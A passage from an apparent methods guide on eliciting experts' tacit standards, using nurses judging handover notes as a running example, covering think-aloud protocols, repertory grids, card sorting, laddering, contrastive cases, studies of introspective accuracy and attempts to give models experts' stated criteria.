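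These results are compatible with an average effect near zero, since the students' gains and losses largely cancelled out and Russo and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy across the four tasks combined. The meta-analysis is good evidence that thinking aloud doesn't generally make people better or worse at tasks, but weaker evidence that a particular nurse who is thinking aloud will judge a particular kind of note as she usually does.

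One explanation that Russo and colleagues suggest for the gambles is that people may take more care over a tedious task, such as multiplying probabilities by payoffs, when somebody is listening. This is worrying for the hospital because a nurse with a microphone in front of her may also read more carefully than a nurse at the end of a shift. The nurse who signed note D might have caught the problem in it immediately if she had been thinking aloud.

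The hospital can easily check whether talking changes the verdicts. Each nurse could judge half the notes silently and half aloud, with the halves swapped between nurses. If the verdicts differ, the hospital has to decide which ones it wants the model to satisfy. It may well prefer the careful ones, because a specification should produce good notes, and reproducing what tired nurses let through would not do that. But it should choose deliberately, and not assume that a criterion from a recorded session describes how nurses normally judge.

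### Why the best judgements can leave the thinnest transcripts

The more serious limitation, which follows from Ericsson and Simon's own account, is that an expert may be unable to report a step that a novice can. People recognise familiar things in roughly a tenth of a second, and the intermediate steps never enter short-term memory. Practice has a similar effect on other skills. Ericsson and Simon compare a practised skill to a compiled computer program, which runs much faster but no longer shows its intermediate results. Even chess grandmasters tend not to mention the information that leads them directly to a move.

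This is a problem because the hospital wants the standards of its most practised nurses, and they picked note A immediately. Klein and MacGregor's interviews had the same weakness. Thinking aloud prevents forgetting, but it can't recover a cue that the nurse never attended to. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of physicians who thought aloud while diagnosing, acknowledges the same limitation.

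Ericsson and Simon defended thinking aloud in their 1998 article, writing that experts have not automated all their thinking and do voice the planning, evaluation and reasoning behind their superior performance. How much experts can report may depend on the task. Choosing a chess move takes minutes and involves comparing possibilities, so there is plenty to report. Rejecting a bad handover note may take two seconds and leave little to report.

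Silence is also hard to interpret. *Temporal Assessment of Self-Regulated Learning by Mining Students' Think-Aloud Protocols* notes that a long pause may mean that the task is very demanding or that the person is doing it automatically. So a nurse might go quiet at both the hardest and the easiest parts of a note. Weighting the criteria in a rubric by how often nurses mention them would be a mistake, since the most practised criteria could get the lowest weights.

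Asking an expert to recall her thoughts immediately after judging can miss much of what she would have said while thinking aloud. Russo and colleagues also had students solve problems silently and then recall their thoughts with only their answer in view. The students made 25% fewer statements about the addition problems than when thinking aloud, and 74% fewer about the visual patterns. Showing people the original problem again may prompt them to reconstruct what they could have thought.

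A better option is to make the task harder. Note D is so bad that the nurse can reject it with little thought, but a note with one questionable omission might make her hesitate and say something useful. The hospital could also record nurses with a year or two of experience, who may still go through steps that senior nurses skip, and then ask the senior nurses whether those steps matter.

### Coding transcripts with language models

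Thinking aloud went out of fashion in cognitive science largely because coding the transcripts takes so long. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated most of the work. They recruited 700 people online to play the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Of the 700, 640 thought aloud and 60 played silently for comparison. Software checked every 20 seconds whether people in the think-aloud group were talking enough, and prompted them to say more if they weren't.

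A speech-recognition model transcribed the recordings. A language model then turned each transcript into a graph of the calculations the player had tried, and a program checked the graph for impossible steps. This left 4,947 usable attempts out of the original 6,400. The researchers discarded 1,240 because the recordings contained nothing relevant, so automatic prompts don't guarantee that people will think aloud.

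To test the coding, two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand and compared their graphs with those of seven language models. Every model agreed with the humans less than the humans agreed with each other, though the better models came fairly close. At the human coders' pace, the full set would have taken 816 hours, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded it in under two hours for $74.

Wurgaft and colleagues also used the silent group to test for reactivity. People who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems, and the silent group solved 53%. The difference was not quite statistically significant. The think-aloud group took about seven seconds longer per problem, but both groups found the same problems hard.

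Models have improved since then. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) reports a test in which two people and a model sorted software-engineering papers into 22 problem categories. The two people agreed with each other on 65.9% of the papers, and the model agreed with them on 67.0% to 81.8%. Sorting papers is a different task from coding speech, but the result suggests that the 2025 shortfall was not permanent.

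Agreement can be misleading, though. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how language models respond when users push them, three human coders at first agreed only moderately (0.46, where 1 is perfect). After one person ruled on the disagreements, the score rose to 0.79. The paper warns that the higher score largely measures how consistent that person's rulings were. It attributes the improvement to the codebook, which contains the written definitions of the labels, rather than to the coders' general competence.

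The hospital would face a worse version of this problem. In the Game of 24, "six times four" has one meaning, and a program can check the arithmetic. But "Says who?" can be read in at least two ways, so a model that always codes it as a request for measurements would be consistent but might still be wrong. A model could reasonably do most of the coding, provided that a nurse helps write the codebook and reviews the ambiguous remarks.

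### Replacing the monologue with a dialogue

A recent proposal, *BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026), abandons Ericsson and Simon's rule altogether. To produce *chain-of-thought* data, written reasoning that can teach a language model to reason similarly, it pairs an expert with a second person who questions the expert's reasoning in a recorded conversation. The specification would then consist of examples of expert reasoning, with no list of criteria. Developers can also have a model reconstruct such reasoning from experts' labels alone, but then no expert has voiced it.

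Zou and Xu argue that experts who write alone skip the steps they find obvious, and that a good partner notices the gaps. The partner has to know enough to follow the expert but not so much that both take the same things for granted. For the hospital, that might be a nurse from another ward. The partner works without a script, and the most powerful question changes an assumption the expert hasn't stated, as when the interviewer asked about note D, supposing the patient had really been fine. The partner also decides when to stop, because an expert who is questioned too much starts inventing justifications.

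Ericsson and Simon would class this conversation as Level 3 verbalisation, so it may change the judgement it is meant to record. That matters less for teaching a model good reasoning than for discovering how the expert normally decides.

Zou and Xu tested the method on judgements about fiction, with themselves as the two participants. They compared 20 samples from their conversations against 20 samples that the same expert had written alone. Three language models scored each sample from 1 to 5, with its source hidden.

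| Quality | Dialogue | Writing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of the reasoning | 4.80 | 1.30 |
| Information density | 3.02 | 4.07 |
| Completeness of the reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 |
| Unstated premises made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Use of "what if" alternatives | 1.50 | 1.20 |

Only the differences in naturalness and information density were statistically significant. The scoring instructions defined naturalness as signs of hesitation, trial and error, and self-correction, which are common in speech but which people usually edit out of their writing. The large difference in naturalness therefore shows mainly that edited speech still resembles speech. The dialogue had no advantage on unstated premises, the measure closest to an unarticulated standard. Zou and Xu suggest that the scoring instructions may have missed a real difference, or that this particular expert already explains a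 lot when writing.

The experiment also can't show that dialogue is better than thinking aloud, because the expert working alone wrote instead of speaking. Zou and Xu believe that even a recording of an expert speaking alone would preserve more of the reasoning than writing does, but they didn't test this. Nor did they test their claims that choosing the right pair matters more than having a good procedure, or that the method would work in medicine and law.

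They did show that it can be quick, as the 20 dialogue samples took about three hours, or nine minutes each. But they didn't train a model on the samples for this paper, so it doesn't show whether the extra hesitation and self-correction would improve a model's judgement. In early work for a companion paper, small models trained on about a hundred dialogue samples kept answering in dialogue form even when the prompt asked for prose. Zou and Xu now recommend rewriting some of the samples as prose before training.

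## Comparing contrasting cases

Interviews and think-aloud sessions mostly deal with one note at a time, so the nurse has to say what is good or bad about it without a comparison. In *contrastive case elicitation*, the elicitor shows an expert cases that differ in quality and asks what distinguishes them. Shown notes A and C together, a nurse who could say only that A "gives me the picture" will probably notice that C leaves out what to watch for.

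"How do these differ?" is easier to answer than "What is good?" because it has far fewer possible answers. A and C describe the same patient in the same words, so the patient, the tone and the numbers can't be the difference. The nurse can also point at the extra lines before she has a name for them. EduTechWiki's *Repertory grid technique* quotes a more general argument that "Compared with what?" is a reasonable reply to any evaluation. Someone who calls a car sporty has other cars in mind, and the description makes little sense without them.

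*Eliciting Expertise*, Shadbolt's practical guide for people who build expert systems, includes an interview with a geologist that shows the effect. The interviewer asks how to recognise dacite, a volcanic rock, and the geologist starts describing a procedure that begins with examining the fresh and weathered surfaces. The interviewer has to interrupt. Later the interviewer asks for the key difference between dolerite and granodiorite, and the geologist immediately mentions quartz.

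### The repertory grid

The psychologist George Kelly published the best-known procedure of this kind in 1955. He wanted to know how people saw the important figures in their lives. In the simplest version, which The George Kelly Society describes, a person considers three people, such as their mother, their father and themselves, and says how two are alike and the third is different. The answer gives a *construct*, a dimension with two named ends, such as "trusting / suspicious". Constructs form the rows of a *repertory grid*, and the people or things they describe form the columns.

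The method also works for rocks, planets and handover notes. In the 1980s, Boose's *Personal Construct Theory and the Transfer of Human Expertise* described the Expertise Transfer System, a program that interviewed experts using Kelly's ideas and could produce a first prototype of an expert system in two hours. Leu and Abbass name Boeing as its main user.

The elicitor follows these steps:

1. Show the expert three cases and ask how two of them are alike and the third differs.
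2. Write down both ends of the construct in the expert's own words.
3. Ask the expert to rate every case on that construct, including the cases that weren't in the three.
4. Repeat with another three until the expert has no new constructs to offer.

Suppose a senior nurse does this with the hospital's four notes. She first ranks them overall, from best to worst, as A, C, B, D. When she compares A, B and C, she says that A and C show what has changed, while B just lists things. With A, C and D, she says that A includes what to watch for, while the others leave her to work it out. With B, C and D, she says that C is short and the others are too long. She gets two constructs from A, B and D: only D has no measurements, and only B sounds like a machine.

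She then rates each note from 1 to 5, where 5 means the first end of the construct. All the ratings are invented.

| Construct | A | C | B | D | Pairs in her order | Pairs reversed | Ties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says what has changed / doesn't | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Short / long | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Says what to watch for / leaves it to me | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.50 |
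| Gives measurements / gives none | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Sounds like a colleague / like a machine | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −0.17 |

The last four columns compare each construct with her overall ranking. The four notes form six pairs, and for each pair the hospital checks whether the construct gives the higher rating to the note she prefers. The score is the number of pairs rated in her order minus the number rated in the reverse order, divided by six. This is a version of Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

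Her ratings on "says what has changed" follow her ranking most closely, but they can't explain why she prefers A to C, because she gives both a 5. She rates A above C only on "says what to watch for". If the hospital adds the ratings on these two constructs, A gets 10, C gets 6, B gets 3 and D gets 2, which matches her ranking. So a construct with a middling score can still be essential, and picking the top few by score might leave it out.

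Her ratings for "short" and "says what has changed" differ only by one point on note A. She may not care about length, since the notes in this set of four that say what has changed also happen to be short. In an example from Shadbolt, an expert rated the planets on seven constructs, and the software found that the ratings for temperature and distance from the sun went together. That link is real because the sun heats nearby planets more, but the link between short notes and useful ones may only reflect which notes the hospital chose. To separate the two qualities, the hospital needs a long note that says what has changed and a short one that doesn't.

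With only four notes, a construct can also score high by luck. One that put the notes in random order would match the nurse's ranking on at least five of the six pairs one time in six. Kelly thought that 25 or 30 constructs might be enough to represent a person's outlook, according to a passage quoted in Science-Education-Research's *Construct repertory test (The method of triads)*. If the nurse named 25 constructs unrelated to quality, about four would probably match her ranking that well by luck. With ten notes there are 45 pairs, so a high score by luck is much less likely.

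The choice of notes also affects which constructs come up. If the hospital had left out D, the nurse would have had no reason to mention whether a note gives measurements, because the other three all do. The set should therefore include every kind of failure the hospital knows about, and the elicitor should vary which notes appear together.

Before a construct goes into a specification, the elicitor must also check that it does more than repeat the expert's verdict. If the nurse had said "useful / useless", the construct would match her ranking perfectly, but the hospital would learn nothing from it. The elicitor would then need to ask what makes a note useful, or show her two notes that differ in usefulness and ask again.

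### Sorting cards and asking why

Rating every case on every construct gets tedious when there are many of them. In a *card sort*, the expert puts the cases into piles, names the piles, and then sorts them again in a different way. In Shadbolt's example, a geologist sorted cards naming 18 igneous rocks seven times, by grain size, colour, where the rock formed, density, and how much olivine, quartz and silica it contained. In *Making Sense of Card Sorting*, Fincher (2005) points out that people choose their own criteria in an open sort such as this one, and that sorting can bring out some knowledge that interviews and questionnaires miss. Sorting is also fast, although Leu and Abbass note that it is less sensitive to small differences than comparing cases in pairs.

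A card sort can also show that a criterion is missing. In all seven sorts, the geologist put dunite, lherzolite and peridotite in the same pile, so none of the criteria he had named distinguished them. If a nurse always put two notes in the same pile but accepted one and rejected the other, she would be using a criterion she hadn't mentioned. The elicitor could then show her just those two notes.

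The hospital could run the sort on a screen. *A comparison of sorting techniques in knowledge acquisition* (Rugg, Corbridge and colleagues, 1992) compared sorting objects, cards and on-screen labels, and found no significant differences in the types of knowledge that people produced. Shadbolt recommends recording the session, because experts make many asides and qualifications while they sort.

*Laddering* starts from something the expert has already said and moves to related ideas. The term covers two slightly different practices. In Shadbolt's version, the elicitor and the expert draw a map of the field together. The elicitor asks for examples to move down the map, for alternatives to move across it, and for what several items have in common to move up. Designers use laddering to uncover people's attitudes, motivations and values (Bennett, 2015). *Teaching Advanced Research*, Bennett's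 paper on design education, reports that one good starting question can lead to twenty minutes of discussion, and that Bennett's students cover only three topics in an hour.

To reach a value, the elicitor can keep asking why something matters. Suppose the nurse has said that a good note tells her what to watch for. The elicitor asks why that matters, and she says she has eight patients and can't keep checking all of them. The elicitor asks why again, and she says she needs to know which one could get worse before morning. The third time, she says she doesn't want anyone to die on her shift.

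The second answer is the most useful for the specification because it explains the criterion and suggests others, such as saying how quickly the patient might get worse. The third answer is true, but every nurse would agree with it and it doesn't rule out any note. A sensible place to stop is the last answer that would lead someone to prefer one note to another.

Experts don't always use their own terms consistently. In Shadbolt's examples, dacite is fine-grained and granodiorite is coarse-grained in the card sort, but both are medium-grained in the laddering interview. An elicitor who had used only one method would have recorded whichever answer it gave as a rule. The same could easily happen with a word like "short", so the hospital should ask the nurse to rate a few notes twice, in different sessions.

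### Changing one thing at a time

The hospital's notes A and C form a *minimal pair*, two cases that differ in only one feature, here the advice on what to watch for and whom to call. If the nurse prefers A, that advice must be the reason, even if she gives a different one. The hospital can make more such pairs by adding or removing one thing. A version of A with two extra paragraphs about the patient's day would test whether she minds length. A version without "since noon" would show whether the time of the change matters to her.

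Minimal pairs can only test features that somebody has already thought of. To find new ones, the elicitor can ask the expert to edit a case herself until her verdict changes. Park, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists*, took this idea from a data scientist building a model for legal text. The lawyers' explanations required too much background knowledge to follow, so the data scientist asked them to make the smallest edit to a text that would change its label, and then discussed with them why the label changed.

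Park and colleagues built the idea into a tool called Ziva and tested it on restaurant reviews. Some participants edited a review so that it was no longer positive, for example by changing "our server was kind" to "our server was rude". Others highlighted the words that justified the label, or shortened the review to the part that mattered. Editing took an average of 107 seconds per review, and highlighting took 39. These averages come from only three to five people per method, recruited through a technology company's chat channels to stand in for experts.

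The extra time may be worth it. Seven data scientists ranked five kinds of output by how useful they would be for building a model. They ranked first the output of a method in which people marked which words referred to a topic, such as food, and which described it. Edited reviews tied for second, and highlighted words came last. In a separate test with 88 crowd workers, those who highlighted words reported more stress than those who edited.

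For the hospital, the elicitor might ask the nurse to delete parts of note A until she would send it back. She removes "since noon" and then "Call the surgeons if you see either", and would still accept the note, since any nurse would know to call the surgeons. She then removes "Watch for fever or a hard belly" and sends it back. Only this last part seems essential in this note, so the hospital can give it most of the weight in the rubric.

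But the order of the deletions may affect the result. The nurse might have accepted the loss of the warning signs if the instruction to call the surgeons had still shown that something was wrong. Trying the deletions in a different order would show whether either line is enough on its own. The starting note also matters. A nurse may insist on warning signs for a patient whose heart rate has risen, but consider them a waste of time for someone going home in the morning.

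Both techniques can also show that a difference the nurse named, such as tone, is real but didn't affect her choice.

### How the techniques compare

Researchers at the University of Nottingham ran controlled comparisons of knowledge elicitation techniques in the late 1980s and early 1990s. *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1990) compared interviews, thinking aloud, card sorting and laddering in two fields, with eight experts in each. The experts were archaeologists who identified either stone tools or pottery, according to *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods* (Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow, 1999), a review of the Nottingham work. Thinking aloud was the least efficient technique. *Laddering* (Corbridge, Rugg and colleagues, 1994) compared four techniques in medical diagnosis, and laddering was the most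 productive.

Shadbolt and colleagues report that sorting and laddering did well across these experiments and tended to elicit different knowledge than interviews and thinking aloud did. Shadbolt also found that experts often distrust sorting and laddering, and may feel that they are performing badly, even when the results are at least as good as those from an interview. A nurse who thinks a card sort is silly could therefore still be giving the hospital the knowledge it needs.

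But the comparisons depend on how the researchers measured success. They turned each session into if–then rules, counted the conditions in the rules, and divided by the total time spent on the session and its write-up. Suppose a 30-minute card sort takes 15 minutes to write up and yields 45 conditions. It scores one condition per minute. A 30-minute think-aloud session that yields 100 conditions but takes 170 minutes to transcribe and code scores 0.5, even though it produced more than twice as many conditions.

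This measure favours techniques that give tidy results, as Shadbolt and colleagues acknowledge. It also includes the effort of coding transcripts, which language models have since cut sharply. Thinking aloud might do much better in a comparison today, especially because the Nottingham researchers found that it brought out some knowledge that was hard to get in other ways.

Counting a rule's conditions doesn't show whether they matter. The geologist's card sort gave a seven-condition rule for recognising andesite, but Shadbolt points out that some of the conditions are redundant, because a fine-grained rock must have formed near the surface. In *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques* (Schweickert, Burton and colleagues, 1987), an expert on industrial lighting later checked the rules from three techniques. The card sort had produced fewer rules than the interview, but she accepted about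 the same proportion from each.

Two other findings matter more for the hospital than which technique performed best. The first is that each person revealed little. In one experiment, 32 geology students together covered their subject well, but each student covered only about 30% of it, even though those who thought aloud rarely misidentified a rock. If each nurse mentioned a random 30% of the criteria, three nurses would cover about 66% and five would cover 83%. Real nurses would probably cover less, because people tend to mention the same obvious things. In Park and colleagues' study, for example, all 12 people who sorted restaurant reviews came up with food quality and customer service.

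Burton and colleagues also found that people who knew nothing about the subject could produce plausible sets of rules using common sense alone. So a sensible-looking list of criteria is no evidence that anyone has drawn on expertise. The hospital could give the same card sort to a few people from its accounts department. A capable language model would probably have guessed any criterion that they also produce, so the interviews should concentrate on the criteria that only the experts produce.

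*Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1995) reviews comparisons of this kind and divides the techniques into studying experts' usual tasks, interviewing them, and giving them artificial tasks such as sorting. It is worth using more than one technique. In *Using laddering and on-line self-report to elicit design rationale for software*, Sherlock and Rugg (2003) combined laddering with comments that web designers made while they worked, and found issues that either technique alone would probably have missed.

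### Building cases for AI models

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) used contrasting cases to work out how an AI model should respond to requests for legal advice. They collected 33 questions, many from an online forum, and held six workshops with 20 legal experts. For each question, the experts considered five types of reply: a warning that the question breaks the rules, a refusal, general advice, a specific answer with facts, and a request for more information. The experts then discussed which features of the question determined which replies were appropriate.

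One question came from the owner of a mobile game company who sold users' data and wanted a legal strategy. The experts said the right reply depended on where the company operated, whether children played the games, what kind of data it collected, what was in its terms of service, and whether its advertisers collected data too.

These dimensions describe the situation, whereas the nurse's constructs describe the note. A specification needs both, because a criterion often applies only in some situations. In an equivalent workshop at the hospital, nurses would identify which facts about a patient change what the note should include. They might mention how recent the operation was, or whether the night staff have met the patient before.

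Feng and colleagues then had GPT-4 write new versions of each question by varying one dimension. In the game company's question, the advertisers collect no data in one version, collect data separately in another, and share data with the company in a third. Members of the public would then rate the replies and correct any nonsensical details. A model would consult the resulting cases as precedents, alongside its general principles.

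The published examples show how hard it is to change only one thing. The owner asked a broad question about legal strategy, but all three new versions ask specifically about privacy, advertising rules and users' consent, and two leave out the millions of users. If a lawyer wanted a different type of reply to one of these, nobody could tell whether the advertisers' behaviour or the narrower question was the reason. Current models would probably be better at following an instruction to change nothing else, which is easy to check with software that highlights every word that differs between two versions.

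Generative Active Task Elicitation, which Li, Tamkin, Goodman and Andreas proposed in 2023, has a language model run the whole session, either by asking the person open questions or by making up borderline cases and asking for a verdict on each. The researchers tried it on content recommendations, moral questions and rules for valid email addresses. People's answers were often more informative than instructions they had written themselves or examples they had labelled, and people reported that answering took less effort. None of these tasks requires professional expertise, so the experiments don't show that a model could choose useful questions for an expert such as a senior nurse.

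A model has a clear advantage here because it can write the next case in response to the last answer. Once the hospital's grid had shown that short notes and useful notes overlapped, a model could immediately write a long, useful note and ask the nurse about it. With a fixed set of notes, somebody would have to notice the problem, write the note and arrange another session.

The cases still have to be believable. Suppose a model adds a heart rate of 108 to note D and leaves "recovering as expected, no concerns" in place. The nurse rejects the note, but perhaps only because no colleague would write it and she suspects a computer error. After each verdict, the hospital could ask her whether she can imagine finding that note on her ward. If not, it should find a real note with the same fault before writing a rule.

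## How accurate experts' explanations are

Interviews, think-aloud sessions and card sorts all rely on what experts say about their own judgements. By now the hospital may have a long list of its nurses' reasons for accepting or rejecting notes. But a nurse can sincerely give a sensible reason that had no effect on the decision, and psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how often people do this.

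### Plausible reasons and actual ones

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which researchers posing as consumer surveyors asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer suggested it.

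Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who explain a judgement usually look for a plausible cause rather than look back at how they made it. A stocking's knit seems a more plausible reason for preferring it than its place on a table. If they are right, outsiders who know only the outline of the situation should give much the same explanations.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this prediction. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five things: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her an excellent academic record, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities, then said how much each fact had influenced each rating. The researchers measured each fact's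 real effect by comparing the ratings of readers who had seen it with those of readers who hadn't. A separate group guessed, without seeing the file, how such facts would influence them.

The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Quality rated | Readers' explanations and real effects | Readers' explanations and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
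| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers explained their intelligence ratings very well, but so did the outsiders (0.98), since it is common knowledge that a good academic record suggests intelligence. The readers' explanations of their other ratings were close to useless, and the outsiders made similar mistakes.

These correlations are less precise than they look, because each is calculated from averages for only five facts. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that the people asked about stockings may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their own data don't hold up once you consider that participants may have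 been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect.

Still, Nisbett and Wilson expect people to overlook the order in which they saw things, contrasts with the previous case, and anything that was absent when they explain a judgment. This should worry the hospital, because a nurse who dislikes a note because something is missing may blame its contents instead. The nurse who called note D "too smooth", and only later noticed that it had no numbers, may have done this.

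In another of their experiments, students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Some versions described the baby's messy crib, and 86% of the students who read that description said it had made the scene more powerful. But students who read the scene without it reported the same emotional impact. So asking a nurse whether she would miss a line can't replace deleting it and checking whether that makes a difference.

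### What the reply leaves standing

Ericsson and Simon accept these results but object to the questions the studies asked. Each woman read only one version of the file, so she had to guess, rather than remember, how she would have rated the applicant without the spilled coffee. Other studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review asked people to generalise over many occasions, to imagine different circumstances, or to answer after the relevant thoughts had faded. Some questions also gave so much background that people could answer without trying to remember.

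The two sides disagree less than it seems. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and plan, and what intermediate results they reach. Ericsson and Simon point out that these are the things people report when they think aloud. They also concede that nobody had yet tested what people remember of these particular judgements when asked in a better way. Their reply therefore explains why the answers were bad, but doesn't show that people can usually say why they reached a verdict.

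When a nurse reading note D says "where's her pulse?", that is good evidence that she looked for a pulse. If she says "I sent it back because it had no pulse", that is a hypothesis about cause and effect, and she could be wrong. The interviewed nurse could also be wrong that she would have rejected note D even if the patient had been fine, because that is a prediction rather than a memory.

### Defending a choice nobody made

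People sometimes explain choices they didn't make. Johansson and colleagues showed this in 2005 by asking people to choose between two faces and then secretly swapping their choice for the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and many gave detailed reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. In later experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

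In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people object when asked to explain a choice they didn't make. The study recruited 50 people online to compare AI answers, which is how developers often collect data for reward models. Each person compared 20 pairs and explained 10 of their choices, each on a separate page that showed one answer. Six of these pages showed the answer the person had chosen, and four showed the one they had rejected. People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps.

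One participant chose an answer explaining that people associated the planet Venus, the "morning star", with Lucifer. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

However, people who didn't object to the swap didn't always defend the wrong answer. In only 42 of the 200 explanations, about a fifth, did people clearly invent reasons based on the swapped answer. Another 69 drew on the answer the person had really chosen, as if they were writing from memory and hadn't read the page carefully. A further 71 were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it".

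The participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Many of the pairs were probably close, and people had little reason to remember which answer they had picked. I expect a senior nurse would notice if someone swapped A for D, but she might not notice a swap between two decent notes that differed in tone. The hospital also most wants her reasons for those close pairs. A simple precaution is to keep both notes on the screen, with her choice marked, while she explains it.

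### Checking stated weights against verdicts

*Judgement analysis* uses an expert's verdicts to check her explanations. The researcher scores each case on a set of cues, collects the expert's verdicts, and runs a regression to find the weights that best predict the verdicts from the cues. The researcher can then compare these *fitted weights* with the weights the expert says she uses.

Suppose the hospital writes eight notes about one patient, one for each combination of three cues: whether the note says what to watch for, whether it gives measurements, and whether it is short. A senior nurse scores each note from 0 to 10. Eight night nurses then work from one note each in a simulation, and the hospital counts how many of ten decisions each nurse gets right. All the numbers are invented.

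| What to watch for | Measurements | Length | Nurse's score | Fitted score | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Short | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | Long | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Yes | No | Short | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Yes | No | Long | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| No | Yes | Short | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| No | Yes | Long | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| No | No | Short | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| No | No | Long | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The formula that best fits her scores starts at 1 and adds 4 points for saying what to watch for (50% of the total weight), 2 for measurements (25%) and 2 for being short (25%). When asked to divide 100 points between the three cues, she gives 50 to what to watch for, 45 to measurements and 5 to length. She is right about the first, but length affects her scores five times as much as she thinks.

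The method can only find weights for cues that somebody has thought to measure. If two cues usually occur together, as short notes and useful notes did in the hospital's original four, the regression can't reliably separate their effects. The eight notes avoid that problem because every combination of cues appears once, but a real study would need many more, since one careless score among eight can shift every weight.

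Early studies of this kind mostly tested clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed them in 1971 and concluded that experts had poor insight into how they weighted information. Nisbett and Wilson read the same studies and were struck that nearly all of them had found at least some match between the weights experts stated and the weights fitted to their judgments. They attributed this match to training, since a clinician can recite textbook weights without introspecting. They suggested asking experts what weights an average colleague uses, to see whether those answers predict the experts' own judgments just as well. Where a stated weight comes from matters less for a specification than for a theory of introspection, because a correct weight is useful whether the expert learned it or introspected.

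Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people had much better insight into their own choices. Members of the American public made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each described by nine attributes in a table. They then said how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between the weights a person stated and those fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. For homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of only 0.44.

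Part of the improvement may come from better statistics. Older studies assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes, but only 40% of these participants did. The rest took shortcuts, such as choosing based on a single attribute, and Morris and colleagues modeled those shortcuts too. They also paid observers to estimate each person's weights from that person's choices. People's own reports explained two to five times as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' estimates did. This is evidence that people know more about their own choices than an onlooker does.

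But a table makes the attributes obvious, whereas a nurse reading a paragraph has to pick out the cues herself. The participants were also ordinary people expressing their own preferences, and the researchers had told them to pay attention to how they chose. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who described themselves as introspective were no more accurate than others. To find the nurses with good insight, the hospital therefore has to compare each nurse's stated weights with her verdicts rather than ask her how good her insight is.

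### Giving a model the stated criteria

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave a model experts' own criteria and measured whether its judgments then became more like those experts' judgments. This is close to what the hospital wants to do.

Nine experts, three of them language-technology researchers and six from the IT industry, scored business proposals that AI systems had written from patents. They scored six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Each expert later filled in a questionnaire about their background, criteria for each quality, and reasoning about some example proposals.

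The researchers then edited the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to imitate one expert at a time. They used AlphaEdit, which makes targeted changes to a model's parameters and is designed to preserve the rest of its knowledge. One version used the expert's background, another added the stated criteria, and a third also added the reasoning. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model matched the expert's score exactly, and the change in percentage points when the researchers added more information.

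| Expert | Background only | Change with criteria | Change with criteria and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| B | 31.9 | −2.9 | −5.8 |
| C | 23.3 | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| D | 20.3 | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| E | 22.8 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| F | 28.2 | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| G | 31.7 | −13.3 | −10.0 |
| H | 34.4 | −3.3 | −7.8 |
| I | 38.6 | −4.3 | −12.9 |

Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for one. Average accuracy fell by about 3 points from 29%, and by about 5 points when the researchers also added the reasoning. Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied on tacit knowledge that their written criteria left out. They also note that the experts wrote the criteria after scoring the proposals, so some may be rationalisations.

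The result gives some reason to doubt rubrics written by asking experts for their criteria, but it doesn't show that the criteria were wrong. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and this version was small even then. Researchers mostly use model editing to change facts, and it may be a poor way to teach a standard. Lin and colleagues didn't try putting the criteria in the prompt, where a capable current model might use them much better. They tested only one model and one editing method. They also report no significance tests, so some of the smaller drops could be due to chance.

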